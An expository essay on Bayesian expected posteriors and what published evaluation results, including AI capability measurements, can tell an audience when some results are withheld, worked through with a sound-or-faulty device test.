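# Expected Posteriors and Selective Disclosure: What Evaluation Results Can Tell an Audience

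## The claim and the terms it uses

The expected posterior is the degree of belief that a person should expect, on average, to hold once she has seen a piece of evidence that she has not seen yet. Selective disclosure is the practice of publishing some true results and withholding others because of what they show. The two ideas meet in an argument about evaluations, a word that covers safety tests of a device, trials of a drug or a teaching method, and measurements of what an AI system can do. The argument starts from a theorem of probability and ends with the conclusion that the public learns from the choice of which results to publish, and not from the results themselves. It has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

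1. Before a test, a Bayesian's expected posterior equals her prior. Averaged over the results she might see, her later belief is the belief she already holds.
2. So results are uninformative on average.
3. Yet published results do move people.
4. So the information lies in which results are disclosed.

Here, a Bayesian is someone whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and who revises them by Bayes' rule. Nearly all the difficulty in the argument comes from the word "uninformative", but explaining it requires defining the other terms first.

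### Credence and conditional probability

Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* links this number to betting. As a first approximation, a person with a credence of 0.8 in rain may be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. But someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse the ticket even at a low price and still be just as confident of rain.

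Most Bayesians accept two rules for credences. The first is that, at any moment, a person's credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, must be non-negative and sum to 1. If her credence in rain is 0.8, her credence in no rain must be 0.2. The second is that, when she receives evidence, she must set her credence in every possibility it excludes to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Her credence in a hypothesis before this update is her prior, and her credence after it is her posterior.

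The second rule amounts to replacing a plain probability with a conditional one, the probability of one thing given that another is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example. About 275 million Americans were alive on 1 January 2000, and roughly 2.4 million of them died during the year, so the probability that a randomly chosen one died is a little under 0.009. Among the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, about 1.36 million died, so the probability of death given that age was 0.082, more than nine times as high. The order of the two items matters, since the probability that a person was 75 or older, given that she died, was 0.57.

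When one of the two items is a hypothesis and the other is evidence, the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis is called the likelihood. It measures how strongly the hypothesis predicts the evidence. Experimenters can often find likelihoods by building a test and trying it on known cases. They usually want the reverse, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and they can use Bayes' rule to get from one to the other.

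### A device that is sound or faulty

Suppose that a device is either sound or faulty, and that a buyer who knows nothing more gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. There is a test, and it is imperfect. A sound device passes it with probability 0.8, a faulty one with probability 0.4. These are the two likelihoods of a pass. (A physician would recognise them. If "sound" took the place of "ill" and "pass" the place of "positive", the test would have a sensitivity, or true positive rate, of 0.8 and a specificity, or true negative rate, of 0.6.)

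It is easiest to picture a hundred such devices, half of them sound, and to suppose that the test performs exactly as its probabilities indicate:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Faulty | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Sixty devices pass, and 40 of those are sound. A buyer who learns that her device passed should therefore give "sound" a probability of 40/60, or 2/3. Of the 40 that fail, 10 are sound, so after a fail the probability is 10/40, or 1/4. Bayes' rule does the same count with probabilities. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the result, and divides by the total probability of that result, whichever hypothesis is true:

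P(sound, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

P(sound, given a fail) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4

A quicker way to check these figures is to use odds (the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false). A sound device passes with probability 0.8 and a faulty one with probability 0.4, so a pass doubles the odds that the device is sound, from 1:1 to 2:1. A sound device fails with probability 0.2 and a faulty one with probability 0.6, so a fail cuts the odds to a third, from 1:1 to 1:3.

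The buyer can almost ignore her prior only because the example sets it at 1/2. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a case where ignoring the prior leads to a mistake. A medical condition affects 1% of people. A test comes out positive for 95% of those who have the condition and for 5% of those who do not. A positive result is therefore 19 times as likely for someone who has the condition as for someone who does not, but the condition is so rare that a person who tests positive has only about a 16% chance of having it. So two people who agree on how accurate a test is can see the same result and end with very different beliefs, because they started with different priors.

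### The expected posterior

The last concept from probability theory that the argument uses is expected value, the average of the values a quantity might take, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of $60, though it never pays $60.

A posterior is a quantity of this kind until the result is known. The buyer knows that her posterior will be 2/3 after a pass and 1/4 after a fail. The bottom row of the table gives the probability of a pass as 0.6 and of a fail as 0.4. Her expected posterior is therefore 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, which equals her prior. According to Premise 1, this equality does not depend on the numbers chosen. The next section gives the short proof.

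Bayesian Spectacles' *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition* describes a question the author put to his fellow Bayesians. They were to consider an unknown chance of success, which they believed was most probably near one half, and give their expected posterior before seeing two trials. Most of them answered wrongly, usually by updating on the average result of one success and one failure, which gives a belief more tightly concentrated around one half than the prior. The expected posterior is the average of the beliefs that the possible results would produce, and it equals the prior.

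Liang gives the intuition behind premise 1 by asking why a person who expects further information to change her mind has not changed it already. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky illustrates a violation of the rule with a case from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described in 1631 how the accusers reasoned. They took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches dissemble. They also counted both fear and calm in prison against her. For such an accuser, every possible observation raises the probability of guilt, which is impossible if his credences obey the laws of probability. If a good life is evidence of witchcraft, an evil life has to be evidence against it. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who follows a single trial hears only one branch of the reasoning, while Spee was able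 to hear them all. The essay defends only premise 1 and does not conclude that evidence is uninformative.

Premise 1 is about ideal reasoners. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies it to a patient's estimated risk of disease as test results accumulate, and concludes that once the estimate includes a result, it has no systematic tendency to keep moving in the same direction. The paper describes this property as an idealization, because the risk figures from a real statistical model only approximate the exact conditional probabilities.

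### Evaluator, discloser and audience

So far one person has held the prior and read the result, but publication involves three roles. The evaluator runs a test or judges its result. The discloser holds the results and decides which to publish. The audience is anyone who forms a belief from what is published. If the maker of the device pays a laboratory to test it and keeps the report, the laboratory is the evaluator, the maker is the discloser, and the buyers are the audience. One party can fill two of the roles, as when a maker tests its own product.

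Premise 3 is that published results change what their audiences believe. The essay *measuring is not enough anymore* gives an example from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and publishes the results itself. METR is best known for a graph of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The essay, whose writer contributed a task to METR's tests, lists people who have used the graph, including journalists at the *New York Times* and *The Atlantic* and two investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who called the performance of AI agents on long tasks the one exponential curve to bet on. It argues that the graph probably brought more venture money into AI, and that evaluators should be more explicit about whom an experiment is supposed to inform. This is only suggestive evidence for premise 3, because an investor who cites the graph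 may have already believed what it illustrates, and a reader's reply to the essay disputes that the graph had the impact claimed. But the argument only needs published results to change someone's beliefs some of the time, which would be odd to deny.

Premise 1 describes an average that a person takes before the result is in, using her own probabilities. Premise 3 describes what happens to people after a particular result reaches them, and it does not require them to be Bayesians or to share the evaluator's prior. The word "yet" implies that the two premises are in tension, but whether they are depends on what premise 2 means.

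### What "uninformative" could mean

Researchers already disagree about what "uninformative" means. One article argued that a large minority of rigorous, large-scale trials in education were "uninformative". Simpson (2019) replied in *Whose prior is it anyway?* that the label depended on how the word was defined, and that the definition depended on the hypotheses chosen for comparison in the article. In the argument about disclosure, the word could mean at least three things.

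"Uninformative on average" could mean that the expected shift in belief is zero, because the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, work through a case that can be put in terms of a coin. An analyst thinks it equally probable that the coin is fair and that it has some unknown bias, any bias being as probable as any other. Five tosses all come up heads, and her credence in the unknown bias climbs from 0.5 to about 0.84. The sixth toss has a 0.80 probability of heads, which would raise her credence by about 0.06, and a 0.20 probability of tails, which would lower it by about 0.24. The rise and fall differ in size, but they balance exactly once weighted by their probabilities. Even so, Metodiev and colleagues write that the analyst "generally expects to gain information", though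 she cannot foresee whether it will raise or lower her credence. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same property to the reasoning of language models, treating a change of belief that could have been predicted from the prior alone as a sign of entrenchment.

"Uninformative" could also mean that belief does not change whatever the result. The entry on Bayes' theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls evidence irrelevant to a hypothesis when the probability of the hypothesis is the same with the evidence as without it, which happens when the hypothesis and its negation predict the evidence equally well. If faulty devices also passed with probability 0.8, the buyer's probability would stay at 1/2 after either a pass or a fail. In Liang's example of a drug test, the result is correct with probability q, and at q = 1/2 the test leaves every prior unchanged. The test in the running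 example does change belief, since it raises the buyer's probability by 1/6 or lowers it by 1/4.

Or the word could mean that the result does not help with a decision. Suppose that a clinic will buy the device only if the probability that it is sound exceeds one half. The clinic buys after a pass (2/3) and declines after a fail (1/4), so the test determines its choice. A clinic that needs the device badly enough to accept a probability of 0.2 will buy in either case, and one that demands 0.9 will decline in either case. The test does not help either of these clinics choose, although its result would change their beliefs as much as those of anyone else who starts from 1/2. Arcand (2013) describes a similar situation in the evaluation of public programmes. Officials approve a programme because they already believe that its benefits exceed its costs, and a Bayesian official's updated estimate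 of the net benefit is a weighted average of that earlier belief and the evaluation's finding. If the earlier belief is favourable enough, even a clearly negative finding may not bring the estimate below zero, and an official who would cancel only at that point continues the programme.

The value of a test in this last sense depends on what a decision-maker stands to gain and lose as well as on what she believes, so it varies from person to person. *Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) shows how to calculate it before the test by averaging utility instead of belief. The calculation takes the expected utility (the probability-weighted measure of how well things turn out for her) that she would have after each possible outcome of the test, and averages these using her prior probabilities for the outcomes.

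Whether the argument works depends on which of these meanings premise 2 has. If it means that there is no expected shift in belief, it is equivalent to premise 1 and equally secure, but it remains open whether it supports premise 4. If it means that results never change belief, or never help with a decision, it would support the step to disclosure much more strongly, but it is then a stronger claim than premise 1 and needs separate support. On any of these readings, premise 4 also needs its own support, because how much an audience can learn from the choice of results depends on what it knows about the rule the discloser used to choose them.

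## The expected posterior and why it equals the prior

The proof of premise 1 takes four lines for a test with two results. Let H be the hypothesis that the device is sound, and let E be the event that it passes.

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H and E) = P(H given E) × P(E)

P(H and not E) = P(H given not E) × P(not E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The first line holds because a sound device either passes or fails, but not both. The next two lines restate the definition of conditional probability, and substituting them into the first gives the last line, whose right-hand side is the expected posterior. With the buyer's figures, the last line becomes 1/2 = 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.4.

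Counting the hundred devices gives the same answer. Fifty of them are sound, of which 40 pass the test and 10 fail. A more accurate test would split these 50 differently, but the total would still be 50.

Metodiev and colleagues derive the equality for any number of results. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after a result is the prior times the likelihood of that result, divided by the result's total probability. To get the expected posterior, we multiply each posterior by the total probability of its result and add the products. The multiplication cancels the division, so each product is the prior times the likelihood. The likelihoods of all the results under one hypothesis sum to 1, because the test has to give some result, so the products sum to the prior. This assumes that the list of results is complete and that the person will follow Bayes' rule whichever result arrives. If she would update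 in some other way, the equality can fail.

The equality is a case of the law of iterated expectations. Under this law, if someone is about to learn Y, the average of the estimates of X she might make after learning it equals her current estimate, or in symbols E[E(X given Y)] = E(X). To apply the law to credences, let X be 1 if the device is sound and 0 if it is faulty, so that the expected value of X is the probability that the device is sound. The law also covers other quantities. For example, a buyer who expects a device to last six years must expect her estimate after seeing the test to be six years on average.

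The word "expected" can mislead here, because the buyer knows that her credence after the test will not be 1/2. Bayesian Spectacles addresses this point, which a reader had raised, and suggests that "average" may be more intuitive. After observing a hundred more trials with an unknown chance of success, an observer would hold a much more definite belief than her prior, whatever the results, but the average of her possible beliefs would still equal the prior.

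### Several tests in a row

Mathematicians call a sequence of quantities a martingale if the expected next value, given everything learned so far, is the current value. Sheffield's *Martingales and risk neutral probability* uses an asset's price as the example: "Given all I know today, expected price tomorrow is the price today." Hart and Rinott's *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) states the version for beliefs. A Bayesian's next observation may raise or lower her credence in a hypothesis, but her expected credence after it, given everything she has already observed, is her current credence.

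Suppose the buyer's device has passed once, so her credence is 2/3, and she is about to run the test again. (Assume that for a device of either kind, the first result has no effect on the second.) She gives a second pass a probability of 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3. A second pass would raise her credence to 4/5 and a fail would lower it to 2/5, so her expected credence is 2/3 × 4/5 + 1/3 × 2/5 = 2/3. If the device had failed the first time, her credence would be 1/4, and after the second test it would be either 2/5 or 1/10 with equal probability, which averages to 1/4.

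So after a pass, the buyer has no reason to expect her credence to keep rising. She is more confident of a second pass than she was of the first, but a second pass would raise her credence by less, and a fail would now lower it by slightly more. Metodiev and colleagues quote the mathematician J. L. Doob, who wrote in 1971 that "the game man plays with nature as he learns more and more is fair".

### How rises and falls balance

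If the average change is zero, the probability of a rise times its size must equal the probability of a fall times its size. For the buyer before her first test, 0.6 × 1/6 and 0.4 × 1/4 both equal 0.1. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives this principle its name and applies it to someone who is already confident in a theory. Such a person expects to see what the theory predicts, and seeing it can add very little to a credence near 1. Their credence must therefore fall by much more in the unlikely case that the prediction fails.

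Suppose an engineer thinks a device has a 0.9 probability of being sound, and she has a test that 99% of sound devices and 50% of faulty ones pass. The probability of a pass is 0.941, and a pass would raise her credence that the device is sound only to about 0.947. The probability of a fail is 0.059, and a fail would lower her credence to about 0.15. The drop is about sixteen times as large as the rise because a pass is about sixteen times as probable as a fail.

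Yudkowsky overstates the effect when he writes that a failed prediction must deal such a person's confidence "a huge blow". The probabilities of the two results determine only the ratio of the fall to the rise, and with a weak test both can be small. If the engineer started at 0.95 and used the buyer's test instead, a pass would raise her confidence to about 0.97 and a fail would lower it to about 0.86.

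The accusers whom Spee described broke the rule more openly. They took it as proof of guilt if a woman fled on hearing that she had been denounced, and also if she stayed, on the grounds that the devil had kept her from getting away. Suppose an accuser gives guilt a probability of 0.3, and would move to 0.6 if she fled and to 0.5 if she stayed. Whatever probability he gives to her fleeing, his expected posterior lies between 0.5 and 0.6, so it cannot equal his prior of 0.3. If he would end with those credences, his credence should already be between 0.5 and 0.6, and her staying should then lower it slightly.

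The rule forbids counting both observations against her. Which one should count depends on how often guilty and innocent women flee. Yudkowsky applies the rule to the wartime claim that an absence of sabotage was evidence of a Japanese-American Fifth Column. Anyone who made that claim had to accept that sabotage would have been evidence against one. He adds that scientists write down their predictions in advance because such reasoning is hard to catch in a single case.

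### Redundant reflection

Metodiev and colleagues restate the property as the "principle of redundant reflection". Once a person has specified her hypotheses and their priors, her probabilities for every future result follow. Thinking about those results therefore gives her no new information, and if it gives her reason to change her prior, her original specification was faulty or incomplete. Metodiev and colleagues do not present the equality itself as new, and they cite statisticians and philosophers who have used it under several names, including van Fraassen, whose Reflection Principle places a related requirement on a person's present credence.

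The new part is a theorem about uniqueness. The equality alone does not single out Bayes' rule. Suppose a cautious reader with a prior of 1/2 moves only to 0.6 after a pass and to 0.35 after a fail, although Bayes' rule requires 2/3 and 1/4. Her expected posterior is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.5, which still equals her prior. Metodiev and colleagues exclude this way of updating by requiring the equality to hold also within every event that the data might reveal, including the event that the device passes. Within each event, the average posterior must match the belief that Bayes' rule gives for that event. They prove that only one way of updating meets this condition, apart from differences on results that have a probability of zero.

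They acknowledge that Bayes' rule is among the assumptions but deny that this makes the argument circular, because the theorem excludes every alternative. But in the device example, the condition for the event "pass" already amounts to requiring a credence of 2/3 after a pass, so the theorem would give someone who doubted Bayes' rule little reason to change her mind. The cautious reader matters more than the theorem for the argument about disclosure, because she satisfies premise 1 while underreacting to every result she sees.

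### When the average follows the truth

The buyer averages over both possible conditions of her device, but it is in only one of them. If it is sound, it will pass with probability 0.8, whatever she believes, and her posterior will average 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 0.583. If it is faulty, her posterior will average 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/4, or about 0.417. She gives these two averages equal weight, so her expected posterior is 0.5. Someone who knew the device's condition would expect her posterior to move towards the truth.

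Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that this happens in general. Their example is a die that Alice thinks is fair with probability 0.9 and loaded with probability 0.1. A loaded die shows a five with probability 1/5 and each other face with probability 4/25. If the die is loaded, four throws in five will show something other than a five, and her credence that it is loaded will drop to about 0.096. When it shows a five, her credence will rise to about 0.118. Most throws therefore move her slightly away from the truth, but her average credence after a throw is 0.10064, slightly above the 0.1 she started with.

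If a hypothesis is true, its expected posterior is always at least the prior, and it is higher unless the test is irrelevant. Each posterior is the prior times a ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by the result's total probability. For the buyer's device, the ratio is 4/3 for a pass and 1/2 for a fail, and its average under her own probabilities is 1, which is the martingale property again. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of each result is her probability times the same ratio, so the expected ratio is the average of the squared ratio under her probabilities. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, which here is 1, so the expected ratio is at least 1.

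Francetich and Kreps asked many economists and statisticians about this result. None had known it and none was surprised, though the more ardent Bayesians complained that it was an unnatural thing to calculate. Good had published essentially the same theorem in 1965, in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, and credited it to Alan Turing. Francetich and Kreps also put a limit on how often evidence can mislead badly. If the device is sound and the buyer starts with a credence of 1/2 that it is, the probability that her credence ever falls below 0.01 is at most about 15%, however many tests she runs.

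With only two hypotheses, if the expected credence in the true one rises, the expected credence in the false one must fall. Hart and Rinott point out that with more than two, the expected credence in a false hypothesis can rise as well. Suppose that a device may be sound, worn or broken, each with a prior of 1/3, and that the three kinds pass a test with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. If the device is in fact worn, the buyer's credence in "worn" rises on average to about 0.37, but her credence in "sound" rises to about 0.39. This happens because the test is good at excluding broken devices but poor at telling sound ones from worn ones. Hart and Rinott show that, even in simple coin tossing, the expected credence in a false hypothesis can go up and down many times as data accumulate. If the observations are independent and the hypotheses make different predictions, this expected credence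 eventually goes to zero.

The buyer can use the move towards the truth in her planning, even though she does not know what the truth is. She now gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5. If the device is sound, she expects to give "sound" 0.583 after the test. If it is faulty, she expects to give "faulty" 1 − 0.417, which is also 0.583. So she should expect her credence in the truth to rise from 0.5 to 0.583, although she expects no change in her credence that the device is sound. This result is called the principle of predicted improvement. It is compatible with the martingale property, which concerns a fixed hypothesis, because it averages her credence in whichever hypothesis is true.

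### Probability, odds and log-odds

The martingale property belongs to probabilities and does not carry over to other ways of measuring belief. One of these is odds, and it is often convenient to take their logarithms, because independent pieces of evidence then add instead of multiplying. Turing measured the result in decibans, by analogy with decibels. On his scale a pass, which doubles the odds that the device is sound, adds about 3.0 decibans, and a fail, which cuts them to a third, subtracts about 4.8. The averages for the buyer's test are as follows:

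| | Before the test | Average after, by her own probabilities | Average after, if sound | Average after, if faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Odds | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Log-odds (decibans) | 0 | −0.10 | +1.45 | −1.66 |

On average, by the buyer's own probabilities, the odds rise, the log-odds fall slightly and the probability stays the same. Changes that cancel on one scale need not cancel on another, because the conversion between scales is nonlinear. For example, a rise in probability from 1/2 to 2/3 adds 1 to the odds, while the larger fall from 1/2 to 1/4 subtracts only 2/3.

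The odds row also shows a result that Good attributes to Turing. If a hypothesis is false, evidence multiplies its odds by a factor that averages exactly 1, even though its probability falls on average. Good also lists Turing's theorem that the average change in log-odds is positive if the hypothesis is true and negative if it is false, and he adds his own condition for comparing the sizes of these two changes when a test has two results. Here the change is smaller if the device is sound, because the test is more accurate for sound devices (80% pass) than for faulty ones (60% fail). An investigator who scored her evidence in decibans would therefore expect a slight downward drift, and would be wrong to take it as a sign of bias.

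### Two people with different priors

The average depends on whose probabilities are used, so two people can disagree about where a third person's belief, or one of their own, will end up. Suppose an observer gives "sound" a probability of 0.8, while the audience gives it 0.5. The observer expects a pass with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. She therefore expects the audience's posterior to average 0.72 × 2/3 + 0.28 × 1/4 = 0.55, whereas the audience expects 0.5, and both calculations are correct given their different priors.

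In *Information Validates the Prior* (2020), Kartik, Lee and Suen prove a general theorem about such forecasts. Two Bayesians, Anne and Bob, know each other's priors and agree on how the results of a test depend on the facts. Anne expects the test, on average, to move Bob's estimate towards her own prior estimate but not past it, and she expects a more informative test to move it further. Bob expects the same of Anne's estimate. By the statistician David Blackwell's definition, one test is more informative than another if adding noise to its results can reproduce the other's.

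A sharper test, which 90% of sound devices pass and 10% of faulty ones, is more informative than the buyer's in this sense. If someone reported its passes as passes only 85% of the time, and its fails as passes 35% of the time, the reports would be exactly as accurate as the buyer's test. The forecasts for both tests and for the two extreme cases are:

| Test | Observer (0.8) expects the audience to average | Audience (0.5) expects the observer to average |
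|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| The buyer's test | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| The sharper test | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Perfect | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a perfect test, the observer and the audience each expect the other's belief after the test to equal, on average, their own current belief, and both know they will agree completely once they see the result. More generally, Kartik and colleagues show that both expect a more informative test to narrow the gap between their estimates further. A particular result can still widen the gap. If the device fails the buyer's test, the observer's estimate drops to 0.57 and the audience's to 0.25, so the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.32.

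When there are only two possible states, as with the device, the theorem holds without further conditions and is equivalent to the result of Francetich and Kreps. The observer's forecast of 0.55 is the average of 0.583 and 0.417, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With more states, the theorem requires that one person's prior lean consistently towards higher states than the other's, and that higher results consistently favour higher states. Without the condition on results, Anne may expect the test to move Bob's belief away from hers.

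Premise 1 therefore allows someone to expect that a publication will shift its audience in a particular direction, provided that person's prior differs from the audience's. Christiano makes such a forecast in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), arguing that publishing what AI models can do would correct people who underestimate them. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on the forecaster's prior. If the device is faulty, the audience's posterior will average 0.417, not the 0.55 that the observer predicted. The forecast also requires the forecaster and the audience to agree on how results depend on the facts, as Kartik and colleagues assume. For a published result, they would also have to agree on when the discloser would have published it.

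## Information without an expected change of belief

According to Premise 2, results are uninformative on average because the expected posterior equals the prior. Two extreme tests show why this doesn't follow. The buyer could toss a coin and call heads a pass, or she could hire an engineer who takes the device apart and never makes a mistake. After the coin toss, her credence that the device is sound is still 1/2. After the inspection, it is either 1 or 0, with equal probability, which averages to 1/2. The expected posterior is the same in both cases, so it cannot measure how much she learns from a test. That depends on how widely the possible posteriors are spread.

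Some economists define information so that it produces no expected change of belief. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) models information as a probability distribution over posteriors whose average is the prior. Under this definition, all information satisfies premise 1, regardless of how much there is.

### Variance and entropy

One measure of spread is variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. The buyer's posterior is 1/6 above its mean with probability 0.6 and 1/4 below it with probability 0.4, so its variance is 0.6 × (1/6)² + 0.4 × (1/4)², or about 0.042. The coin toss would give a variance of 0 and the perfect inspection 0.25. With two hypotheses, the expected rise in a person's credence in the truth is twice this variance. The buyer's expected credence in the truth therefore rises by about 0.083, from 0.5 to 0.583.

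Another measure is the expected fall in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and for a credence p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 1/2 and 0 when the person is certain. A pass would lower the buyer's entropy from 1 to 0.918, and a fail would lower it to 0.811. Her expected entropy after the test is 0.6 × 0.918 + 0.4 × 0.811, or about 0.875, so she expects the test to remove about 0.12 bits. The perfect inspection would remove the whole bit.

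A particular result can leave someone less certain than before. If an engineer starts with a credence of 0.9 and the device fails the buyer's test, her credence drops to 0.75 and her entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.81 bits. But her expected entropy, averaged over the test's possible results, falls from 0.47 to about 0.42 bits. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that no test can increase expected uncertainty, whether measured by entropy or by any other function whose graph is concave (never below a straight line drawn between two of its points). The proof uses the fact that the posteriors average to the prior.

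### Good's theorem

Variance and entropy do not depend on what the buyer wants. A theorem that Good published in 1967 connects evidence to decisions. If someone maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, making a free observation before she acts never lowers her expected utility, and raises it if the result might give her a reason to act differently.

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Someone betting on a horse may know only that the champion jockey will ride it, or may know much more. If probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, the probability based on less evidence is as correct as the one based on more. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the probability based on more evidence. Good answered that acting on that probability has a higher expected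 payoff. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who compared the expected gains of a bettor with more and with less information.

To apply the theorem to the device, suppose that the buyer gains 1 by accepting a sound device, loses 1 by accepting a faulty one, and gets 0 if she rejects it. Her expected utility from each action is then:

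| | After a pass (probability 0.6) | After a fail (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1/3 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 1/3 | 0 | 0.2 |

Without the test, she must take the same action in both columns, and either one averages 0. With the test, she can accept after a pass and reject after a fail, which gives her an average of 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2. Among a hundred devices, she would accept the sixty that pass, gaining 40 and losing 20, for a net gain of 20.

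The general proof starts with the action that would be best without the test. After any result, the best action for that result has at least as high an expected utility as this one. So if we average over the results, weighted by their probabilities, choosing after the result does at least as well as choosing before it. As Bradley and Steele (2016) write in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, "the average of maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average."

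The proof depends on premise 1. For a buyer with credence p, accepting has an expected utility of 2p − 1, which is linear in p. Its average over the possible posteriors is therefore its value at the expected posterior. This equals what accepting is worth to her now only because the expected posterior equals the prior. The proof that evidence is worth having thus uses the same property that was supposed to make evidence uninformative. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) argues in the opposite direction, using the value of information as one justification for the martingale property. Graves extends the theorem to people whose evidence is itself uncertain, such as a buyer who cannot read the result clearly.

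Good's theorem guarantees a gain only on average, and only by the decision-maker's own probabilities. The buyer may still accept a faulty device that passed, and someone with a different prior may expect the test to harm her. Suppose the buyer's credence that the device is sound is 0.55, so she would accept it without a test. By her own probabilities, the test raises her expected utility from 0.10 to 0.26. But an observer whose credence is 0.8 expects her to get 0.60 without the test and only 0.56 with it, because the observer thinks most of the devices she rejects after testing will be sound. So the theorem does not guarantee that a well-meaning discloser will expect a publication to help its audience.

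### Tests that change beliefs but not decisions

The buyer's test helps her only if a pass would make her accept and a fail would make her reject. A pass doubles her odds, so it can lift her credence above 1/2 only if she starts above 1/3. A fail divides her odds by three, so it can bring her credence below 1/2 only if she starts below 3/4. If her prior is outside the range from 1/3 to 3/4, the test has no value for this decision. At a prior of 0.9, for example, her credence would be about 0.95 after a pass and 0.75 after a fail, so she would accept in either case, and her expected utility is 0.8 with or without the test.

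*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves the general condition that information has no value exactly when an action that is best at the prior is still best at every posterior that might result. Torsell slightly overstates the value of evidence when he writes that the gain is positive unless the set of best actions is the same after every result. If the buyer starts at exactly 1/3, a pass brings her to 1/2, where accepting and rejecting are equally good, and a fail leaves rejection as the only best action. The sets differ, but she loses nothing by rejecting in both cases, so the test has no value to her.

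A comment on the essay *the principle of predicted improvement* suggests that evidence is valuable because we expect it to raise our credence in the truth, but this can be only part of the explanation. At a prior of 0.9, the buyer still expects her credence in the truth to rise by about 0.014, but the rise does not improve her decision. It could still matter to her if a second test followed.

### Blackwell's ordering

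The value of a test depends on the decision, so two people can disagree about which of two tests is better even if they agree about how accurate both are. Suppose there is also a stress test, which every sound device passes and 30% of faulty ones fail. The next table compares it with the other tests for a prior of 1/2. The sharper test is the one that 90% of sound devices and 10% of faulty ones pass.

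| Test | Possible posteriors | Variance | Expected fall in entropy (bits) | Gain to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer's test | 0.67 or 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Stress test | 0.59 or 0 | 0.044 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Sharper test | 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Perfect inspection | 1 or 0 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.50 |

The expected posterior is 1/2 in every row. The stress test scores higher than the buyer's test on variance and entropy, but it is worth less to the buyer. The clinic that would accept a probability of 0.2 prefers the stress test, because the buyer's test cannot change the clinic's choice, while the stress test would occasionally stop it from buying a device that is certainly faulty.

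Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment more informative than another if, in any decision problem, a statistician can achieve with the first whatever expected losses she can achieve with the second. He relates this to a condition that does not involve decisions, namely that adding noise to the first experiment can reproduce the second. The second is then a degraded version, or "garbling", of the first.

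The buyer's test is a degraded version of the sharper test, since a clerk can imitate it by reporting 85% of the sharper test's passes, and 35% of its fails, as passes. When the buyer receives a reported pass, the probability that the original result was a pass is 0.71, so her credence is 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.1, or 2/3. Degrading a test mixes its posteriors, which pulls them towards the prior without changing their average. A discloser who withholds some results can also degrade the information that reaches the audience, and how much depends on the disclosure rule.

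No one can do better with the degraded test than with the original, because anyone who has the original results can degrade them as the clerk does and then act as she would have acted on the clerk's reports. It is much harder to prove the converse, that if one test is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be a degraded version of the first. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two hypotheses and left the general case open; QuantEcon credits the full theorem to his later work.

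Blackwell's ordering leaves some pairs of tests unranked, because neither is a degraded version of the other. The stress test can lower the buyer's credence to 0, which no degraded version of her own test could do, and her own test can raise it to 0.67, which no degraded version of the stress test could do. A test that ranks above another reduces expected uncertainty at least as much on every concave measure. A higher score on entropy alone does not establish the ranking, since the stress test has one without ranking above the buyer's own test.

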